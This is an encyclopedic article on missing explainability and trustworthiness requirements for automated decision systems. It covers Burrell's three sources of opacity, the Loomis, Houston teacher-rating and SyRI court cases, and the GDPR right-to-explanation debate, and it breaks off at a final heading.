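# Missing explainability and trustworthiness requirements for AI, and the debate over what counts as an adequate explanation

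## Automated decisions, black boxes and what "explanation" can mean

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which people can understand why a computer system produced a given output. It became a public issue in the 2010s, when lenders, employers, welfare offices and courts were turning to software for automated decisions. An automated decision is a decision about a person, called the decision subject, that software makes or that relies heavily on the software's output. Some laws already required explanations. American lenders had owed refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and a 1995 European directive gave people a right to learn the logic behind automated decisions about them. But these duties were patchy, and few rules required anyone to show that the software was trustworthy. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers broadly agreed that decision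 subjects lacked something they ought to have, but disagreed about what an adequate explanation would be, partly because they used the word "explanation" for several different things.

### From past cases to a decision

Most of these systems work by prediction. A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers, including facts about each person and whether they repaid. A training procedure searches for the formula that best reproduces the known outcomes from those facts, and this formula is the model. When someone new applies, the lender enters their facts into the model, which returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

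An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that training has produced the formula

z = 4 − 3 × (debt ratio) − 0.5 × (late payments) + 0.1 × (average age of accounts, in years)

where the debt ratio is the share of available credit that the person has used. The estimated probability of repayment is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a form that statisticians call logistic regression. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.6, two late payments and accounts four years old on average gets z = 4 − 1.8 − 1 + 0.4 = 1.6, or a probability of about 83 percent. The lender requires 85 percent and refuses the loan. Training fixed the weights in this formula, but the lender picked the threshold, and no amount of study of the weights will show why it is 85 and not 80. Real credit scores can have the same form. FICO, the company behind the best-known American scores, has used logistic regression and cited interpretability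 as a reason, as Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes.

Sometimes a person makes the decision with the help of an automated score. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered an assessment with COMPAS, a program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record to justify a six-year prison sentence. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how COMPAS had calculated its scores, because its developer regards the algorithm as a trade secret.

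### Three sources of opacity

A black box is a system that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, because the process is secret, too complex, or both. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of this opacity, each needing a different remedy.

- Secrecy: a company or public body keeps the workings to itself, and disclosure, to the public or to an auditor bound to confidentiality, removes the obstacle.
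- Technical illiteracy: most people cannot read code even when it lies open in front of them, so they need education or an expert who reads it for them.
- The scale and complexity of machine learning: a model may combine so many inputs and weights that its own engineers cannot follow it, and here the options are a simpler model, new methods of explanation, or no machine decision at all.

Chesterman similarly distinguishes proprietary, complex and "natural" opacity, and argues that the law can already handle the first two because courts can order a company to produce information and routinely call expert witnesses. Natural opacity is the new difficulty. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it came up with its strategies. They didn't need to explain a game, but a sentencing court does need explanations. Chesterman warns that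 opacity can let inferior decisions go uncorrected, hide impermissible grounds such as race, and make a decision illegitimate where the reasoning matters as much as the result.

A system can also have several sources of opacity at once. A court order might have given Loomis's lawyer the COMPAS formula, but the lawyer would then have needed a statistician to interpret it. If the formula had been a large neural network, the statistician might not have understood it either. Secrecy is almost the only obstacle with the three-input loan formula above, because anyone with a calculator can check the refusal once the lender publishes the formula.

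Researchers disagree about how permanent the third source will be. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, has substantially shifted its priorities. It now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new ways of describing how models think. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the research company Goodfire, offers a more hopeful working hypothesis. Neurons, the small computing units of a network, long seemed to combine unrelated functions. From preliminary audits of one open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job and that only 2 to 4 percent are still not understood. Even if that estimate holds up, knowing what single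 neurons respond to would not by itself explain why a particular applicant did not get a loan.

### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

A person who asks the lender for an explanation may be after the general rules or after the reasons for one refusal. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare a system-level explanation to explaining how gravity works or how to bake a cake: one sets out the rules without mentioning any particular falling object or cake. An explanation of a decision, they argue, should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. It should answer at least one of these questions:

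- Which factors weighed most in the outcome?
- If one particular factor had been different, would the outcome have been different too?
- Why did the system treat two people who look alike on paper differently, or two who look different alike?

In the loan example, the formula and the threshold together explain the system, but the refusal has several explanations. The debt ratio lowered the applicant's total by 1.8, and the late payments lowered it by 1. With one late payment instead of two, the probability would have been 89 percent and the lender would have approved the loan. A debt ratio of 0.55 would also have been enough for approval. All of these statements are true, but a lender who sent the applicant only one of them would leave out a good deal.

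Technical writers call an explanation of a whole system global and an explanation of a single decision local. Górski (2026) uses these terms for credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. With a formula this small, every local explanation can be calculated from the global one. This does not work for large neural networks, where a local explanation may apply to little beyond the case at hand. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

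*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, separates outcome-based explanations, which describe what happened in a particular decision, from process-based ones, which describe how the system is governed across its design and deployment. A process-based explanation might cover who tested and approved the loan model without mentioning debt ratios.

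### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Lipton found that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they used it to mean at least two things. One was transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Another was post-hoc interpretation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works.

There are three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The loan formula is transparent in all three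 ways, but the same type of formula with several thousand inputs would not be simulatable. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. Even in a decomposable model, the weights can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether old age, infancy and immune deficiency are also inputs, so a reader who takes the weight at face value can be badly misled.

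An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to read and follow, which depends as much on its size and inputs as on its type. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has given its output. It may be a sentence, a picture or a set of similar past cases. It may also be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, as the tools LIME and SHAP do, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because an organisation can keep its most accurate model and still explain it.

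Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what the system actually did, and post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to have it. Lipton describes a program in which one model chose the moves and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, described the strategy in words. Those descriptions could be plausible and still misrepresent the moves. People also give plausible but false explanations, as when an admissions officer cites "leadership" for a decision actually based on race. Lipton remarks that human decision-makers are interpretable only after the fact. This is a reason to ask no more of machines, but also a reason to be wary of any explanation whose main merit is that it satisfies the listener.

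### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller treats them as synonyms, while Górski reserves "interpretable" for models that a trained person can understand directly. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues treat interpretability as dependent on the reader and sort the people around a system into six roles: those who create it, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, supplied its training data, or examine it. One person can hold several roles. In their bail example, the judge both operates the system and makes the decision, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners if there is an appeal. For automated decisions, five audiences matter most.

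- The decision subject may want to understand the decision, to contest it, or to do better next time. These are the three purposes that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017).
- A professional user, such as a doctor, judge or loan officer, has to settle how far to rely on the output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the case of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and later the reasoning about one particular patient.
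- Developers look for faults to repair and for ways to improve the model.
- A regulator checks compliance with the law, including rules on fairness, safety and privacy, and will usually care about patterns across many cases.
- A court reviews a decision already made. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the system must then have stored its explanations or be able to regenerate them exactly as they stood, which may be very costly where the model keeps updating.

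A counterfactual explanation that serves an applicant well may be of little use to the developer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) goes further and argues that whether a text or diagram is an explanation at all depends also on the recipient's knowledge and goals, and on the situation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that whether an explanation is good also depends on the legal and social context.

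Recourse means steps that a decision subject can take to get a better decision next time. Contestability is the person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and get it reversed. The refused applicant can seek recourse by paying down debt. But if one of the two late payments is a clerical error, the applicant has grounds to contest the decision, and advice about paying down debt would not address the error.

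The audiences' interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand. This fear has some basis. Lipton observes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. If the refused applicant owes 6,000 dollars on a limit of 10,000 and the bank raises the limit to 11,000, the ratio falls below 0.55 and the applicant qualifies for the loan despite being no better able to repay it.

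### Justification and trustworthiness

Explaining how a decision was made does not show that it was right. A justification gives the reasons why a decision was right under the rules that govern it. Miller observes that a justification need not describe the actual decision-making process, so an organisation could justify a decision on good grounds that played no role in producing it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from the way legal decision-makers give reasons, treats the explanation as one part of the justification. On that view, the organisation's defence would be incomplete.

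Górski takes two terms from the philosophy of science, the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (what supports it), and argues that borrowers need the second. In one of his examples, a feature attribution shows that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards a rejection. That explanation could be perfectly faithful and still count against the decision, because it would give the applicant grounds to argue that the lender had discriminated by age. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes how early expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, only recited the rules they had applied. Researchers found this inadequate and turned to justifications, which risked persuading users without informing them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates four functions, and fulfilling one does not automatically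 fulfil the others: showing which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome, why the standards are just, how the person can correct or review the outcome, and who approved and supervises the judgment.

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trust, an attitude that users grant, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and a system can have one without the other. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites evidence that users' expertise and personality also predict trust, though neither is related to the system's quality. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alon Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it would change when the model's trustworthiness changed. If loan officers would rely on the scores just as much after a worse model replaced the original, their trust was unwarranted. Trusting a system too much leads people to misuse it,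 and trusting it too little leads them not to use it.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, among whom she counts firms and government bodies. This is a reason to define trustworthiness broadly, as whether a system and those who run it deserve to be relied on. An explanation that makes people comfortable with an unreliable system increases their trust without making the system more trustworthy. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on financial and institutional audit, makes the same distinction in arguing that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well.

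There are five competing views on how to address the lack of explainability and trustworthiness requirements for AI. Some hold that the law already gives people a right to an explanation, others that separate methods can explain a black box from outside, and others that high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand directly. A fourth group puts tested performance ahead of explanation, and a fifth holds that people are owed a justification and a way to contest the decision. All five views can be assessed by asking whether explanations describe what the system did, whether they help the people who get them, and whether law can specify and enforce them.

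## What the rules lacked in the 2010s and early 2020s

Between 2016 and 2020, courts in Wisconsin, Texas and the Netherlands ruled on automated scores that the people concerned could not check. The courts had no statute on explainable AI to apply. The American judges relied on the constitutional right to due process and the Dutch judges on the right to respect for private life, and they reached different results.

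### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence after he challenged the use of COMPAS. The COMPAS report had rated him a high risk on all three of its scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It was attached to a presentence report, which warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation.

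Loomis argued that due process entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, and that no one could test a score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe, the developer, weighted the factors. The court answered that he could check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He had seen the same report as the judge and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

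Under this reasoning, the loan applicant in the previous section could confirm the two late payments but not learn how much each one counted. The applicant could therefore catch a clerical error, but not a badly chosen weight or an unsuitable comparison group. In Loomis's case, the lawyers disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted as a risk factor, while the state maintained that the program only compared men with other men. An expert witness testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court noted that the scores relied on a national sample and that Wisconsin had not yet completed a study validating COMPAS on its own population.

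The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must also carry written cautions, including that the developer has invoked trade secrecy, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. These cautions give a judge reason to doubt the scores in general, but no way to find out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Lawyers for both sides could answer few questions about how it worked, and the court had refused to accept a brief from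 Northpointe.

Loomis's case was a weak test of the principle. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence had it been imposed without the tool. Critics still thought the reasoning was wrong, and Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) argued that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), so the case produced no national ruling on the question.

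### Teacher ratings in Houston

Teachers in Houston had more success with the same constitutional guarantee. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), decided by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned EVAAS, a rating system that the software company SAS ran for the school district. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the result into five bands. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest band. In 2012 the school district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and over the next few years it reported that 20 to 25 percent of them left each year.

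A teacher in the lowest band could not find out whether SAS had calculated the score correctly. The company kept its equations and source code secret, even from the district. The district did not audit the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far greater access to the code. If someone did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because recalculating would cost money and might change every other teacher's score. Even a small mistake could change a teacher's band, since scores of −2.01 and −1.99 fell in different bands.

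Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. Smith concluded that the teachers were in the same or a worse position, because a drug test detects a substance while EVAAS was supposed to measure something intangible by a disputed method. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

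The ruling was narrower than many later accounts suggest. Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but he dismissed the teachers' other claims. By "accuracy" he meant only that SAS had applied its own method properly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures and the teachers' own expert had accepted that EVAAS scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The two sides then settled, and the teachers never saw the formula. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able to meet the constitutional due process standards".

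### Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) went further and struck down the law behind a scoring system. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), combined records from tax, welfare, immigration and municipal authorities to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A risk model awarded points for suspicious signs, with more points for rarer ones. Anyone who scored above a preset cut-off became a potential hit. After analysts checked the result, the authorities might receive a risk report naming that person as worth investigating. They could keep the report for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

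The state kept the indicators, the model and the data used in each project secret. The law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or even that a risk report about them existed. The government announced each project in advance in its gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a report on them. But only those who suspected something had a reason to ask.

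Officials insisted that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. The judges wrote that they could not tell whether this was true, because the state had given them no information they could verify. The state said it withheld the details because citizens who knew the indicators might adjust their behaviour. If the officials' description was right, a person could have followed the whole model easily, and only secrecy made it a black box.

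The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that authorities may use risk profiles. But it found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion into private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. People could not defend themselves against a report whose basis they did not know. Nor could anyone rule out that the model picked people by poverty or immigrant background. This was a serious worry because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. If the law gave no insight into the model, the judges held, it would at least need other safeguards to compensate. One safeguard they found missing was an independent review of each project before it began. They did not decide whether SyRI also broke the GDPR, the European data protection law that had applied since 2018.

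### The law on the books

The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive had already given people the right to ask an organisation for "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing of their data. This right applied at least to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated things such as a person's creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

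People made little use of this right, partly because of how legislators wrote it. It covered only decisions that software made alone, so it might not apply if an official glanced at the score before signing. The directive did not define "logic", and a person had to know about the decision and ask. Under the preamble, the right should not harm trade secrets, although secrecy could not justify refusing all information. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, had to tell a woman which data had gone into her score but not how the formula weighted them. The Wisconsin court drew much the same line two years later under a different body of law.

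Trade-secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret can last indefinitely, whereas a patent holder must publish the invention and loses the monopoly after a fixed term. Trade secrecy therefore suits a company that sells scores. Public bodies were still free under trade-secret law to refuse systems they could not inspect, and Houston could have demanded a contractual right to audit EVAAS.

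The clearest gap was that neither American nor European law required every organisation to test an automated decision system before using it on people, or to record how it was built and how well it worked. Some industries had such duties. American banking regulators had issued guidance in 2011 telling banks to validate and document their models, and medical device law covered some diagnostic software. Smith pointed out in a footnote that most states set standards for drug-testing laboratories, but that nothing similar yet existed for teacher ratings. The GDPR introduced impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. The Dutch state had carried out one assessment of the SyRI legislation before the GDPR applied, but none for individual projects.

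### What experts asked for

Computer scientists and researchers began to publish demands while these cases were still running. In 2017 the American policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, issued its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. The statement has seven principles: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. The explanation principle is mild, since institutions "are encouraged to produce explanations" of both the general procedure and specific decisions, particularly in public policy. The accountability principle is firmer, since institutions should answer for their algorithms' decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reached them. The council also wanted institutions to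 test their models routinely for discriminatory harm and to keep records that auditors could use if someone suspected it. An organisation could therefore follow most of the statement while using a system that nobody could explain.

In October 2017, the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, recommended that agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems", as set out in the AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*. The institute used the term broadly, including systems licensed from vendors and models that nobody had reviewed or validated. At a minimum, it wanted public auditing, testing and review. On this reading, a complicated model could stop being a black box if outsiders could examine it. Kate Crawford, who cofounded the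 institute, argued in the AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government* that agencies could disclose how a system worked and performed without publishing its code.

AI Now also compared AI with new drugs, which need trials before release and monitoring afterwards, but conceded that AI had no standard methods for such trials. Nobody could yet meet this demand in 2017, because a law requiring standard tests would have had few to refer to. The institute also overstated its evidence when it wrote that the Houston lawsuit had exposed the rating algorithm as deeply flawed. Smith had found that teachers could not verify their scores, not that the scores were bad.

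The strictest demand came from a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament. Witnesses quoted in its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), disagreed about whether AI needed to be intelligible at all. An Nvidia engineer said that people already rely on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and that engineers can break them into pieces and test those. Others thought it unrealistic to hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose own decisions can be impenetrable. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems that pass standardised tests, however they work.

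The committee was not persuaded, and concluded that it is "not acceptable to deploy" an AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a Canadian law firm's summary, notes that the committee was prepared to accept a loss of "power and accuracy" in return. The committee's report made only a recommendation, which the government was free to ignore, and did not settle what would make an explanation satisfactory or who would judge.

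### A wave of voluntary principles

Companies, governments and professional bodies responded mostly with statements of principle. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 such documents, 73 of which mentioned transparency or a related concept.

The most influential came from a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines turn this into seven requirements:

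- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Transparency covers keeping records that let others trace a decision, providing explanations, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. The requirements are based on four ethical principles, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) quotes as "respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability".

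The group used "explicability" to mean open processes, honesty about a system's purpose and capabilities, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. It wanted this mainly because people cannot properly contest a decision without such information. It accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. When they cannot, an organisation might instead need to make the system traceable and auditable and communicate clearly about its capabilities. The degree of explicability needed depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. When AI significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a suitable and timely explanation, adapted to their expertise.

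This is a sensible compromise, but "as far as possible" lets a developer who prefers a complex model declare an explanation impossible, and the guidelines appoint nobody to check. Following them was voluntary, because the expert group could only advise, and there was no regulator, penalty or complaints procedure. The guidelines did include an assessment list that organisations would fill in themselves. It was mainly for developers and organisations using AI, and the Commission planned to test it in the summer of 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

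Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the group, attacked the result the same month in a newspaper article, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*. He used "ethics washing" to mean that industry organises ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and delay real regulation. He complained that the group had many members from industry and only four ethicists. His task had been to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The candidates included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. The final text contained no red lines, only "critical concerns". He also called the phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

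Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, defended the guidelines in *Establishing the Rules for Building Trustworthy AI* (2019) as a clear benchmark for responsible AI development. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepted that companies misuse ethics but warned against rejecting moral reasoning as a result. Later events partly supported both sides. The European Union's 2024 AI Act turned several of the seven requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems and banned some forms of social scoring, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation. But between 2019 and 2024, people subject to AI decisions could not enforce the guidelines.

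American officials also relied on voluntary standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Its authors, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, proposed that an explainable system should do four things:

- Explanation: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
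- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The third principle requires an explanation to reflect faithfully how the system reached its decision, which is separate from whether the decision was accurate. The fourth would have mattered in Wisconsin, where nobody had established that COMPAS worked on the state's offenders.

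NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* followed in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as safety, privacy and reliability. The framework gave organisations a common vocabulary and a procedure for documenting risks, both scarce in 2017. It set no threshold that a system had to meet, and its use was voluntary.

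### Missing law or unused law

Some rules did exist. American lenders had to tell applicants why they were refused, Europeans could ask about the logic of automated decisions, and constitutional and human rights law was enough to stop two of the three systems. Part of the problem was therefore that people did not use existing law, or that courts read it narrowly. Loomis and the Houston teachers both invoked due process, but the Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check the inputs, while Smith required that the teachers be able to check the calculation.

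But these laws had large gaps. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds public bodies, and it helped the Houston teachers because their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs. A private employer could have used the same secret ratings without violating that guarantee. Rights that depend on a request are also useless to people who do not know that a system has scored them. Civil society groups, supported by a trade union, brought the successful claims against SyRI. Two individuals had joined them, but the court declared their claims inadmissible.

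Wider use of existing rights would not have produced the missing tests either. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and still had no validation study of its own four years later. Houston used EVAAS for several school years without auditing it. If either had released the formula, the people being scored could have checked the arithmetic, but they would still have lacked evidence that the scores were reliable enough for deciding anyone's job or sentence.

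## The view that the law already gives people a right to an explanation

Some people responded to the complaints of the 2010s by arguing that Europe had already dealt with them. The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. Unlike a directive, it binds organisations in every member state without national legislation, and the maximum fine for violating people's rights under it is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before it applied, researchers, officials and journalists said it would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. No article of the GDPR uses that phrase, and lawyers argued for years over whether the right exists.

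### Four articles and a recital

The dispute concerns four articles, which bind organisations, and one recital, a paragraph of the preamble that only guides how courts interpret the articles.

| Provision | When it applies | What it provides | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | An organisation collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and expected consequences | Yes |
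| Article 14(2)(g) | An organisation obtains the data from someone else | The same | Yes |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | The same | Yes |
| Article 22 | A decision rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions and safeguards | Yes |
| Recital 71 | A court interprets Article 22 | A list of safeguards that includes an explanation of the decision | No |

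The lender in the loan example falls under Article 22 if its software refuses everyone below 85 percent and no employee looks at the application. It may decide this way only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the lender must at least let the applicant reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 repeats these safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Much of the early debate was about this added right.

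### The claim and the denial

Two Oxford researchers, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), made this claim famous in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They told computer scientists that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them, which they saw partly as a protection against unintended discrimination. In their simulation, every member of two groups had the same 95 percent chance of repaying a loan, and the algorithm lent only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 90 percent. With samples of 500 people, it approved the whole majority group but refused the minority whenever that group made up less than 30 percent of the population, because a smaller sample made the estimate less certain. Members of the minority would have needed to know this lending rule, not just their estimated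 chance of repaying, to understand why they were refused.

The legal part of the paper was thin. The paper's first version relied on Recital 71, and a later one relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied that the claim confused different kinds of explanation. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of why it reached a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Applied to the loan example, these distinctions give four combinations.

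| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | The lender names the three inputs and says that a low score can lead to a refusal | The lender can give the same information |
| Why this decision came out as it did | Normally impossible, since there is no decision yet | The lender gives the applicant's 83 percent, the data behind it and the weight of each input |

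They argued that Articles 13 and 14 require only a general explanation of how the system works, given before any decision is made, because an organisation has to give notice when it obtains the data. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) likewise describes this as a duty to inform people upfront. The public was hoping for explanations of specific decisions after they were made.

Article 22 does not provide a right to an explanation either. Its list of safeguards does not include one, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a recital can help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Wachter and colleagues thought the list was clear and needed no interpretation. They also objected to fining organisations for neglecting a duty that no article spelled out.

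The drafting history seemed to confirm this. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. The European Parliament wanted to add one to the article itself, which would have made it binding. The Council, which represents national governments, proposed putting it in a recital instead, and the final text did so. They concluded that the omission from Article 22 looked deliberate.

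Article 15 was harder for them, because people can use it at any time, including after a refusal. They answered that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, and that an organisation can only "envisage" future consequences. National practice under the 1995 directive also supported them. French and British law let people learn which factors counted but not their exact weights, much as the German court had ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores. Germany had also enacted a separate right to the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision, which would have been unnecessary if the "logic involved" already included them. Austria was a partial exception, because its data protection commission once stated that the logic included the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

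Even if a court found a right to an explanation, it would cover few decisions. The directive's loophole for decisions that were not "solely" automated had survived, so a lender might escape the rules by having an employee sign each refusal without reading it. Parliament had proposed the wording "solely or predominantly", but the proposal failed. In the SCHUFA case, the German court held that there had been no automated decision, since the score only prepared a decision that a person made. It was also unclear whether Article 22 bans solely automated decisions or merely lets people object to them. If it merely lets people object, an unlawful decision would stand until someone who knew about it complained.

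The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people have a "right to be informed" about how a system works, and they thought courts might go further. Judges might hold that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it, or they might interpret the "logic involved" in Article 15 to include the reasons for a specific decision. Wachter and colleagues called this interpretation of Article 15 plausible but unlikely, though the Court of Justice adopted it in 2025.

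### The reply from "meaningful information"

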